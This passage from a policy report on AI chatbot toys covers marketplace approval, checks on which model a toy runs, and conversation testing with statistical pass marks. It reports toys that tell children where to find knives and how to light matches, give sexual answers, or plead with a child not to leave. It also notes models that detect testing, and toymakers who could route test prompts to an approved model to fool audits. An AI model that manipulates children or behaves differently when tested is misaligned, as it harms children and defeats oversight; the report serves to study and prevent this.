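The two states' definitions focus on emotional attachment, one of the coalition's concerns. But a toy without a memory can still tell a child where to find knives or how to light a match. A toymaker could therefore remove the memory to satisfy New York's law and leave the dangerous answers unchanged.

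A marketplace also has to identify AI toys. If it relies on sellers to tick a box marked "AI", the Hong Kong firm can list the fox as an ordinary plush toy. A keyword search returns too many products, as the thousands of results reported by Senator Duckworth's office (2026) suggest. It would be better to ask sellers for an explanation whenever a toy has a microphone, a speaker and a wireless connection. Sellers of some walkie-talkies would be asked too, but they could answer in a minute.

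### What a certificate proves

In the United States, a toy for children aged 12 or under already needs a children's product certificate. The manufacturer or importer issues it, based on tests by a CPSC-accepted laboratory, to certify that the toy meets federal safety rules. The main toy standard, ASTM F963, covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, flammable materials and toxic chemicals. It limits how loud a toy can be but not what it can say, so an AI toy could pass every test and still explain how to strike a match.

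Amazon's approval process for toys relies heavily on paperwork. Seller Assistant, which makes software for Amazon sellers, describes checks on safety documents, supplier invoices and photographs of the stock. These checks help establish that a toy is genuine and physically safe. Compliance Gate's *Amazon Toys & Children's Products Requirements Guide for Sellers* notes that Amazon can change its requirements at will. Amazon could therefore add a conversation test without waiting for Congress.

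Paper certificates are also easy to fake. A seller can alter the product name on a real laboratory report, or attach a real report for one toy to a listing for another. In 2026 Amazon and UL, a company that tests and certifies products, sued over e-bikes with allegedly false safety certificates. A marketplace that collects reports without checking them, as the European Commission says Temu often did, gains little assurance that the products are safe.

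One remedy is independent verification. In September 2025 Amazon began requiring it from toy sellers in the EU and Britain, in place of documents the sellers uploaded themselves. A seller has to file a test request and work with an outside testing company, which either tests the toy or validates its existing documents. A seller who forges documents then has to deceive the testing company as well as the marketplace.

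Verification costs burden small sellers most. When an Amazon moderator wrote on the company's American forum that all children's toys would need annual testing, sellers of handmade and discontinued toys objected. A $1,000 test adds 33 cents to the cost of each toy fox in a batch of 3,000, but $50 to each of a woodworker's 20 toy trains. Annual tests could also miss changes to AI toys, because a company that changes its model the day after a test could use the old result for almost a year.

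### The toymakers' objections

Miko has the best case against a category ban. It told Giella that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose models in Miko's own child-safety tests, that it is certified under COPPA (the American children's privacy law), and that PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails. PIRG's researchers did find improvements in the Miko 3, and parents can turn its chatbot off, but Amazon still removed Miko's toys.

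Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Outsiders cannot judge a company's internal benchmark without seeing the questions, and a privacy certification mainly concerns how a company handles children's data. PIRG's praise is more credible because PIRG sells no toys, but it tested only seven of them. Franz argues that nobody has proved any AI toy safe and beneficial for children. That standard is demanding, since few ordinary toys could be shown to benefit a child's development. It would be fairer to require proof that a toy seldom gives dangerous answers before it is sold.

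*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objects more generally that California treats a toy with filters and parental controls like one with no safeguards, so makers have no reason to compete on safety. This is partly right. The California bill has no route to early approval, however well a toy performs, and a toy probably still "includes" a chatbot even if parents can switch it off. But makers keep some incentive to compete on safety because they can sell in other states and the ban ends in 2031.

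The toy industry's trade body opposes moratoriums and prefers further study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). The Toy Association's *Statement on internet connected toys* cites privacy law and an ASTM standard for makers of all kinds of connected products. Neither was written to decide whether an AI toy should discuss subjects such as matches with a child. Padilla answers that California's toy laws deal with physical dangers such as toxins and choking, and that a pause gives the state time to write rules for the new dangers. But neither state's ban orders any agency to study the toys or write those rules, so the bans could expire with the same questions open.

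A ban makes more sense relative to approval when a larger share of the products in a category is unsafe. Suppose 50 AI toys apply to a marketplace, and 40 of them are unsafe. A reviewer who catches 90% of the unsafe toys and clears 80% of the safe ones will approve four unsafe toys and eight safe ones, so a third of the approved toys are unsafe. If only 25 of the 50 were unsafe, the same reviewer would approve two or three unsafe toys and 20 safe ones, so about 11% of the approved toys would be unsafe.

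We think a temporary ban is reasonable for toys aimed at young children while most of these toys are poor and the tests are unproven. But a toymaker should be able to sell a toy before 2031 if it submits the toy to independent testing, accepts repeat tests after each major change and meets a published standard.

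## Checking which model is inside a product

If an approval lapses when the toymaker changes the model, the marketplace needs a way to notice the change. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares Amazon's new screening of AI toys to the checks it might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. An inspector can cut open a life jacket to check the foam, but opening the toy fox won't show which model it uses, because the model runs on a computer in California.

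### What a marketplace would need to know

The marketplace would need to know who sells the fox, who makes it, which model and version produce its answers, and what instructions and filters the toymaker has added. The marketplace would use the names of the seller and toymaker to contact them after an accident, and it would need the other details because they largely determine what the fox says.

Models differ a great deal in ability. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several freely downloadable models on the same school maths problems. The large version of Meta's Llama 3 solved 88%, the small version 65%, and a small model from the French company Mistral 36%. The small models also did worse on a general knowledge test. These scores show what a toymaker may give up by switching to a smaller model to save money, although they don't measure how a model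 talks to a four-year-old, and newer models do better. Compressing the large Llama model to make it cheaper to run barely changed its maths score, so some undisclosed changes matter much less than others.

The version matters because developers often sell a model under both a general name, which always points to the latest release, and dated names, which point to fixed releases. If the toymaker's software uses the general name, the model inside the fox can change without the toymaker doing anything.

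Two toys with the same model can behave differently. PIRG found that the guardrails toy companies add vary in effectiveness, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

### What PIRG found in March 2026

PIRG's report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys* looked at which models toymakers claimed to use and how easily a toymaker could access them. It identified over 20 toys sold online whose makers claimed they ran on OpenAI's models and five whose makers claimed they ran on Google's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News article. All the developers involved bar young children from their own chatbots.

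| Developer | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Did it ask PIRG about products for minors? | Toys claiming to use its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | No | Over 20 |
| Google | 13 | No | Five |
| xAI | 13 | No | Some |
| Meta | 13 | No | None reported |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Some |

Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG's testers applied for developer access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Most of the AI companies required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Anthropic's question about minors was also easy to get around. NBC News found that Anthropic never showed its extra rules for products used by under-18s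 to developers who signed up as individuals instead of organizations.

Google and OpenAI have different rules for toymakers. Google forbids customers from using its models in products directed at under-18s or likely to attract them, so the five toys appear to break its terms. OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and has told them they are responsible for keeping children safe. It also says it runs automated checks for harmful use.

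PIRG counted advertising claims, some of which look doubtful. A few toymakers misspelled OpenAI's product names or said that one toy used both OpenAI's and Google's systems. A toymaker might well name a famous model it doesn't use, because the name helps sell toys. The study is better evidence that nobody was checking than of how many toys ran on each model.

### The seller's identity

The cheapest check is verifying the seller's identity, which American marketplaces already have to do for larger sellers. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers third-party sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods worth at least $5,000 in total on a marketplace within a year. The marketplace must collect and verify each such seller's bank details, tax number and contact information, and suspend sellers who do not provide them. Once a seller's yearly revenue there reaches $20,000,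 buyers must also be able to see the seller's name and address.

The Hong Kong firm would reach the first threshold when it sold its 200th fox, whereas the EU's trader checks apply before the first sale. A dishonest firm could stay below the threshold for longer by splitting its sales between several accounts. Even a perfect check would only establish who the seller is. The act does not require sellers to say who made the toy or what runs inside it, and a two-person trading firm may not know.

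### A declared list of components

A marketplace could ask the toymaker for an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, data and software in a product. It extends the software bills of materials that companies already use to find which of their products contain a faulty piece of code. Two widely used formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for machine-learning models.

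The fox's list would name its speech recognition software, the dated version of its language model, its filter and its voice software. It could also include a hash of the instructions. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. The toymaker could keep its instructions secret, but after an accident a court or regulator could demand the text and check it against the hash.

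The list may be wrong because the toymaker lied, forgot to update it or relied on a supplier who misled it. But a signed false statement gives the marketplace a clear reason to end the approval, and it may help a family in court.

### Signed model files

A cryptographic signature can show that a model file is genuine. The developer hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files came from that developer and have not changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

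Signatures would work well for a toy that runs a small model on its own chip, because the marketplace could ask for the files and compare them with those in a toy it had bought. They do not help much with the fox, because the marketplace never sees the model's files, and a valid signature on a file does not show that a server is using it. A signature also does not show that the model is suitable for children.

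### Confirmation from the model developer

The model developer knows which accounts use its models, so the marketplace could ask it. The toymaker would provide its account number and written permission for the developer to answer. The developer would confirm that the account is open and that the developer's terms permit use in a children's toy, and say which model version the account uses. This check would have stopped the five toys that claimed to use Google's models, because Google would have had to say either that the toymakers were not customers or that they were breaking its rules.

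However, an account in good standing does not show that the fox uses it, since the toymaker could keep the account to satisfy the marketplace and get the fox's answers elsewhere. A tester could make that harder by asking the fox a nonsense question, such as whether purple walruses collect stamps, and noting the time. If the developer keeps logs, it could search the account's records from that time for the question. Finding it would show that at least this exchange went through the approved account.

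FoloToy kept advertising an OpenAI model after OpenAI suspended the company. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may be lying, may have opened an account under another name, or may be using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. A developer could detect a second account by properly checking its customers' identities, but it has no account to check when a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

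### Identifying a model from its answers

Without the developer's help, a tester can still ask a model what it is. Many models will give their family name and developer, but hidden instructions can easily make the answer wrong. For example, a toy instructed to be a cheerful fox will probably answer that it is a fox. When Cai and colleagues instructed three other models to present themselves as Meta's Llama, the check became much less accurate, although a model occasionally still replied that Mistral had trained it. Models correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

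Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a statistical test that does not rely on what a model says about itself. Applied to a toy, it would work like this:

1. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the toy and to a reference copy of the model that the toymaker claims to use.
2. A computer compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character.
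3. It averages these counts for pairs within the reference answers, pairs within the toy's answers, and pairs with one answer from each.
4. It adds the two "within" averages and subtracts twice the "between" average.
5. It mixes all the answers together, deals them into two random piles and calculates the score again, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random scores are as high as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

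Suppose two reference answers match in 12 places on average, two of the fox's answers match in 14, and a reference answer matches one of the fox's in only 9. The score is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal, so the score would be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77% of the time. When one of 13 models was swapped for another, it detected the swap in every trial, except for swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than $1.

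Later methods need fewer answers from the product or reveal more about it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and others that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, and typically 100 from a reference model on the tester's own computer. That would suit a toy that talks slowly, but the tester needs the reference model's internal probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely disclose in full. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Its method is also meant to identify the model that produced the answers and estimate what share of them came from a substitute. The paper evaluates it on 16 models from ten families.

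### Evasion and false alarms

A toymaker that expects a test could try to evade it by using the approved model for most replies and a cheaper one for the rest. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute. Their substitute was a compressed version of the same model, so a completely different model should be easier to detect.

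The toymaker could also recognise the test. The prompts in *Model Equality Testing* included fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which a four-year-old would not say to a toy fox. The toymaker's server could send such prompts to the approved model and children's questions to the cheap one. Testers could use ordinary children's questions instead, but many models probably give similar answers to "What do foxes eat?", so the test would need more questions.

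Honest companies can fail these tests too. Cai and colleagues found large differences between copies of the same model even at a reputable hosting company, apparently because of differences in the software that ran them. A failed test is a good reason to question the toymaker, but it does not prove that the toymaker cheated.

### A talking toy is harder to test

Both research teams compared written text, so their accuracy figures may not hold for a toy that speaks. A tester has to record the fox and transcribe its speech. If the transcription software drops one letter near the start of an answer, every later character shifts out of line with the reference answer. Missing punctuation could also make the right model look wrong. The tester could reduce these errors by having a synthetic voice read the reference answers aloud and transcribing them with the same software.

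Testing by speech is also slow. At 20 seconds per exchange, 250 answers take about 83 minutes, or longer if the tester has to restart the fox after each answer to clear recent exchanges from its memory.

The fox's instructions cause a bigger problem, because a reference model that has not been told to be a cheerful fox will answer differently even if it is the model the toymaker declared. The tester therefore needs the instructions, the filter and the settings that control how random the answers are. Having these makes the test more useful, because a match then suggests that the product uses the whole declared system, not only the declared model.

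Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on extra examples, has a similar effect. In *Model Equality Testing*, the test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one round of training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. A toymaker that fine-tuned its model to be gentler with children could therefore fail the test. The test doesn't measure whether a change made the toy safer, so the tester would need a reference copy of the fine-tuned model.

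A marketplace can avoid most of these difficulties by asking the fox the same questions on the day of approval and a month later, then comparing the answers. The voice, instructions and fine-tuning should be the same on both days, and the tester doesn't need to know what they are. A difference in the answers would not show what the toymaker had changed, but the marketplace could ask the toymaker to explain it. With 50 toys and monthly tests, a 5% false alarm rate would still lead to about 30 unnecessary inquiries a year. Reducing the rate to 1% would cut that to about six, but the test would miss more real changes.

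### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust answer to hidden substitution. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of exactly which software and model files they loaded. A checker can compare the hashes in the statement with those the developer published, which makes the signed model files useful for checking remote services.

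The slowdown seems bearable. In a trial with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, the secure mode cut total output by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. Persuading companies to offer the secure mode is the harder problem. The checker also has to trust the chipmaker and be able to inspect the software that runs the model.

For the fox, someone independent of the toymaker would have to receive the statement. The fox's answers pass through the toymaker's server, which could get a valid statement from one computer and the answers from another. To prevent this, the fox's app would need a direct, encrypted connection to the secure chip. That connection would bypass the toymaker's own filter unless the filter also ran on the chip.

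### What is feasible now

For a toy with a remote model, a marketplace could start by asking the toymaker for a component list, a promise to report changes, and permission to question the model developer. It could then buy the toy under another name, record 250 answers, and repeat the recording every month. Testing 50 toys this way would take about 70 hours of conversation a month, but a laptop with a loudspeaker and microphone could do most of it unattended.

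Model developers would have to supply the rest:

- an answer, for each named account, on whether the developer permits its use in a children's toy;
- the dated version that the account uses, and notice before that version changes;
- a log search when a tester reports a marked question;
- access to the same version and settings, so that testers can run the toymaker's instructions on a reference copy.

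None of this requires a developer to reveal how its model works. Customer confidentiality is also a weak objection if the toymaker has agreed to the disclosure. Developers may still see little benefit in answering, and Landymore writes that OpenAI would not meaningfully clarify which model FoloToy was using. A marketplace has no direct power over OpenAI, but it can refuse to list a toy if the model's developer won't answer, which would give toymakers a reason to buy from developers that do. If a toy runs on a downloaded model, the company hosting the model would have to confirm which one it is. If that company is the toymaker itself, the marketplace would depend mainly on its own repeat tests.

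## Testing how a product behaves

Even if a marketplace knows which model runs the toy fox, it has to talk to the fox to learn what it will say to children. Consumer groups and journalists have done most of the public testing of AI toys so far. They found serious faults in toys on sale at large retailers, but their tests were too small to show how often a toy goes wrong.

### Four rounds of toy tests

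PIRG has tested AI toys for two of its yearly safety reports. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of tests, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises the second. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers three toys, and Tangermann reports on the tests NBC News ran in 2026.

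| Test | Toys | Conversations | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRG, November 2025 | Curio's Grok (a plush rocket), Miko 3 (a small robot on wheels) and FoloToy's Kumma bear | Questions on sensitive subjects, in short chats and in chats of ten minutes to an hour | Descriptions of the answers |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Curio's Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 | Set questions and free play by voice, on accounts for ages 6 to 13 | Share of outputs unsuitable for children, using its own rubric |
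| PIRG, November 2026 | Seven, including Kumma, Miko 3, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Questions on sensitive subjects, in shorter and longer chats | Descriptions of the answers |
| NBC News, 2026 | Contixo's Pixie-Paw cat and others | Questions during play sessions | Descriptions of the answers |

PIRG bought a fourth toy in 2025, a $97 robot, but it could not hold an internet connection for long enough to test.

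In 2025 PIRG's researchers asked the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. With the user's age set to 5, the Grok rocket declined to answer most of these questions but suggested where to look for plastic bags. Miko 3 said where to find bags and matches. Kumma, which has no age setting, also said where to find knives and pills. A year later the GoLabs panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo bunny, a toy for children as young as three, gave directions to bleach and batteries. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) mentions a similar fault in a toy yeti from Ebloma.

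Conversation length made a large difference. In short chats, all three toys in the 2025 test tended to avoid sex, drugs and violence. In longer ones, Kumma talked explicitly about sex and brought up sexual subjects the researchers had not mentioned. The Grok rocket kept to its limits. Miko 3 remembered a few prompts at most, so it could hardly hold a long conversation, which made it duller but safer. In 2026, the panda's and bunny's filters also became less reliable as chats went on.

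In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in its own models, saying that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" (quoted by Murray and colleagues). One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and after an hour the toymaker's instructions are a small part of that text.

The testers also examined how the toys respond to a child's affection. In 2025, Miko 3 told a researcher that it would be very sad if he left, and once responded to a goodbye by making a frightened face and covering it with its hands. When Common Sense Media's testers called a toy their best friend, it agreed, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

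Some faults had little to do with the model. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then talked about the game. A Ropet robot pet took photographs of a PIRG researcher even though a setting that should have prevented this was switched on. Some of the toys NBC tested switched from English to Mandarin without warning, and others struggled to spell "apple". A tester who only typed questions to the toymaker's server would have missed the mishearing and the photographs.

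PIRG's second round is especially useful because it included toys that had done badly before. Kumma had given the most explicit answers in the 2025 report, but in 2026 it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Giella reports that Miko 3 protested less often when researchers said goodbye. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after its bunny gave PIRG explicit answers in 2025, but the bunny gave them again in 2026. A toymaker's announcement of a fix is therefore weak evidence until someone retests the toy.

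### What the results leave open

Common Sense Media found 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable, but its testers had asked some of their questions to see how the toys handled sensitive subjects, so a child would not necessarily hear bad replies at the same rate. The rubric also covered more than danger. For example, the researchers found that answers were often too complex for young children.

In Common Sense Media's own poll, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and another 33% were unsure. The organisation concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report. Parents surely miss a lot, but the 4% is a share of parents, while the 27% is a share of replies. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, a child who heard ten replies would have about a 96% chance of hearing at least one bad one (1 − 0.73^10 ≈ 0.957),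 and nearly every family would run into the problem on the first afternoon. The rate in ordinary play is probably well below 27%, though nobody outside the toy companies can say by how much.

The samples of toys were small as well. Two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 gave both sexually explicit answers and directions for finding dangerous objects. Even if PIRG had picked the seven at random, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 4% to 71% of all AI toys having the same faults. This uncertainty matters because the case for a category ban depends partly on how many of the toys are unsafe.

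A toymaker can fairly object to some of the prompts. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to use the word that triggered Kumma's response, and Tangermann writes that NBC's testers "easily coaxed" the Pixie-Paw into its graphic accounts of atrocities. Adult testers also speak more clearly than small children and know what they are looking for. But these tests can also understate the danger. PIRG's longest chats lasted an hour, while a child may talk to a favourite toy every day for months. And a toy that answers a question safely once may not do so again, since PIRG's researchers got different replies to the same question.

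### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a marketplace's testers hold 300 conversations with the fox and hear nothing harmful. If a fraction *p* of the fox's conversations are harmful, and the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 conversations, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty.

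If 300 test conversations produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That is not very reassuring for a popular toy. If 10,000 children own one and each has ten conversations a day, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 bad conversations a day.

| Clean conversations | Highest failure rate still plausible | Bad conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
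| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good toys. Suppose the limit is one bad conversation in 10,000 and the fox's true rate is half that, one in 20,000. It would average 1.5 failures in 30,000 conversations and would pass, with no failures, only 22% of the time. Allowing two failures in 63,000 conversations gives parents the same assurance, and the fox would pass 39% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing either test, a toymaker would need a failure rate much lower than the limit.

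Testers need far fewer conversations if they ask leading questions. Suppose fire comes up in one of every 200 ordinary conversations. If testers raise fire in 300 conversations and find no failures, the failure rate when fire comes up is below 1%, so the toy fails on fire in fewer than one in 20,000 conversations overall. Showing the same thing with ordinary conversations would take 60,000 of them. The testers would have to repeat the exercise for knives, medicines, sex and every other subject on their list, and they would need the toymaker's logs to find out how often children raise each one. Leading questions are a legitimate test as long as nobody mistakes the failure rate they produce for the rate in ordinary play.

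### What a clean test can miss

The rule of three applies only to conversations like those in the test. Suppose the fox gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 exchanges during the first twenty exchanges of a conversation, and once in 200 after that. Testers who hold 300 conversations of ten exchanges each have a 74% chance of hearing no harmful replies. A child who talks to the same fox for an hour, at 20 seconds an exchange, has about a 55% chance of hearing at least one. Holding fewer, longer conversations in the same testing time would have exposed the problem.

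Subjects that nobody thought to include are harder to cover. Few toymakers probably had a test about massacres in the Second World War before NBC asked the Pixie-Paw about one. Complaints, reviews and children's real conversations can suggest new subjects, but the list will never be complete.

Buyers can also change the AI model in some toys. Kumma ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default in 2025, but its owners could choose other models on a web page. In PIRG's tests, the bear gave its most detailed account of how to light a match when it ran a model from Mistral. Testers would have to repeat the test for every model an owner can select. If the toymaker switches models afterward, the old result is very weak evidence of how the new system behaves.

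The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some models also detect when they are being tested. A toy may therefore behave better in a laboratory than at home.

### Who should test

The toymaker is in the best position to run a large test because it can send written questions straight to its own server, read the logs and fix a fault the same day. But it also wants to sell the toy, so its results need checking.

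An accredited laboratory is more independent, and toymakers already pay laboratories to check for small parts and toxic chemicals. However, those laboratories would need new staff and a common standard for conversations. Without one, a toymaker could choose the most lenient laboratory.

The marketplace earns a commission on sales, so it may not judge a best-selling toy fairly. But it can buy toys without the maker's knowledge, and it sees complaints about them first. The most sensible arrangement is to split the testing between the toymaker, a laboratory and the marketplace. The toymaker would run the large written test and hand over every transcript. The laboratory would repeat part of that test with questions the toymaker has not seen, and talk to the physical toy. The marketplace would set the pass mark, pick the laboratory so that the toymaker cannot, and keep testing after approval.

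For this to work, the toymaker has to let the laboratory exchange written messages with the same system that answers children. Holding 30,000 conversations of 40 exchanges aloud with one talking fox, at 20 seconds an exchange, would take about nine months without a break. A dishonest toymaker could connect the laboratory to a better model than the one in the toy. The laboratory can guard against that by asking a shop-bought fox some of the same questions aloud and comparing the answers.

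### Automated testers and graders

Human testers cannot hold 30,000 conversations with every toy, but they can have a second language model play the child. They give it a role, such as a bored four-year-old who has just seen birthday candles, and it talks to the toy fox for 40 exchanges. In other roles, it could repeat a question ten times, change the subject without warning or refuse to say goodbye. A third model then grades each reply in the transcript against written rules.

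An imitation child is likely to be too articulate. Real four-year-olds mumble, leave out words and call things by the wrong name. Testers could base the imitation on recordings of children at play, made with their parents' consent, and also play some of those recordings to the toy. This would reveal faults like Miko 3's trouble with its own name.

The grader flags some harmless conversations and misses some harmful ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of conversations, people have to read about 300 harmless transcripts out of 30,000, which is tedious but possible. A miss does more damage, because nobody looks at that transcript again. If the grader misses one harmful conversation in five, 30,000 apparently clean conversations only support an upper limit of one in 8,000 on the rate of harmful conversations, not one in 10,000. The laboratory can measure the miss rate by adding a few hundred transcripts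 that people have already judged harmful. It should also have people read a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed.

### Pass marks by age

All three toys that PIRG tested in 2025 said where to find plastic bags. That answer could put a toddler at risk of suffocation, but it is ordinary for a nine-year-old packing a lunch. A single pass mark for all children would be too lax for toddlers or too strict for older children. Common Sense Media also gives parents different advice by age, recommending no AI toy companions for children aged 5 and under and extreme caution for those aged 6 to 12.

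A marketplace could start from rules like these:

| Subject | Ages 3 to 5 | Ages 6 to 9 | Ages 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, knives, medicines | No location or method; send the child to an adult | The same | Safety rules, but no method |
| Plastic bags | Send the child to an adult | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer |
| War and massacres | Change the subject | Brief facts | Fuller facts without graphic detail |
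| Sex | Send the child to an adult | Send the child to an adult | Basic biology, if a parent has allowed it |
| "I have to go now" | Say goodbye | Say goodbye | Say goodbye |

If the advertising gives a lower age than the label, the rules should apply to the lower age. Testers should also try the youngest account setting the toy offers. Common Sense Media's accounts started at age 6, which leaves out some of the children most likely to carry a plush toy around.

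The acceptable failure rate should depend on how serious the failure is. For answers that could lead to an injury or are sexually explicit, a limit of one in 10,000 conversations at every age would be reasonable. One in 100 might be acceptable for milder faults, such as a confusing answer or a slightly sulky goodbye.

On some subjects, it makes more sense to tell buyers what a product does than to fail it. All three toys in PIRG's 2025 test talked about religion, mostly by saying that people believe different things. Some parents would be content with that, but others would not want a toy to discuss God with their child.

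A toy could satisfy all these rules by answering every question with "ask a grown-up", and a marketplace would then reward toymakers for selling toys that barely talk. The test therefore also needs harmless questions, about dinosaurs, bedtime and why the sky is blue, and the toy should have to answer perhaps nine in ten of them sensibly.

### Retesting after approval

The toymaker should have any new model or rewritten instructions tested before connecting them to children's toys. The laboratory should start with every question that has produced a bad answer from that toy. It can then run a fresh sample, which doesn't always have to be as large as the first. For instance, if a change has raised the fox's failure rate to one in 500, 1,500 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A sample that size would be much less likely to reveal a rise from one in 20,000 to one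 in 10,000, so the laboratory should repeat the full test when the toymaker switches to a completely different model.

Because some changes will go unreported, the marketplace should also buy toys at random, set them up with ordinary parents' accounts and test them without warning. PIRG does this on a small scale for its yearly reports, but a toy that gets worse in January could go unnoticed until the next report in November.

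One bad answer in a random test needs a quick response, but which response should depend on what the toy said. Clear instructions for using matches would justify suspending sales the same day, while a muddled answer about medicine might call for another 300 conversations on that subject first.

### What testing would cost

No published price list covers this kind of test, so the figures below are assumptions for one toy with one model and one set of instructions.

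| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written conversations | 30,000 at five cents each in computing fees | $1,500 |
| People reading transcripts | 600, at five minutes each and $40 an hour | $2,000 |
| Automated conversations by voice | 300, taking about 67 hours of equipment time at $15 an hour | $1,000 |
| Hour-long sessions with human testers | 20 at $40 | $800 |
| Toys | Three at $39 | $117 |
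| Planning and report | 50 hours at $40 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $7,400** |

People's time costs more than computing. If the grader flagged 5% of conversations instead of 1%, reading them would take 150 hours, and the total cost would rise to about $11,400. If the laboratory couldn't exchange text directly with the toymaker's server, it would have to hold all 30,000 conversations aloud, which would cost around $100,000 in equipment time alone.

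A monthly retest might use 1,500 written conversations, one newly bought toy and five hours of a tester's time, and cost a little over $300. A year of retests would cost about $3,800 and bring the first-year total to roughly $11,200. That is $3.73 for each fox in a batch of 3,000, or nearly a tenth of its $39 price. For a toy that sells 100,000 units, it would be 11 cents per unit.

Small toymakers could share some of this cost. If a plush rabbit and the fox use the same server, model, instructions and filters, one written test would do for both, and the laboratory would only need to repeat the voice tests for the rabbit. A toymaker could also save money by limiting a toy to a fixed list of replies. If the fox chose from 2,000 checked replies, testers wouldn't need statistics about what it might say, because two people could read the whole list in a day or so. They would still have to check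 that it doesn't give an unsuitable reply to a serious question.

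## Removing listings and keeping them off

When a test or a complaint suggests that a toy is unsafe, the marketplace can remove the listing within minutes. Keeping the toy off the site is harder, as a case in Britain shows.

The campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny called Luocute, which was listed on both Amazon and eBay. When an adult spoke to it as a young child would, the bunny gave sexualised answers. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Amazon began removing the toy after questions from the newspaper Byline Times. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) summarises a Guardian report of 23 November in which Alliance 4 Children said the bunny was back within about 48 hours under a different seller. Another campaign group, Set@16, gives the same figure in *UK Government Urged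 to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026). Amazon has since removed the second listing, but the dates suggest it could have been up for as long as two weeks.

### From the notice to the buyers

A removal usually starts with a notice. Anyone can send one to Amazon's EU store, which gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has recognised for their expertise (Amazon's *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). A notice about the toy fox should include a recording and a date, because a reviewer who asks it about matches only once will probably hear a harmless answer.

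Marketplaces do not always answer even official orders. In spring 2025, national authorities checked 1,741 offers of childcare products on 47 marketplaces and sent 252 orders about dangerous goods or missing information. The European Commission's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* reports that 52 of those orders were still unanswered when it was written. The five very large marketplaces had left 26% of their orders unanswered, and the smaller ones 12%.

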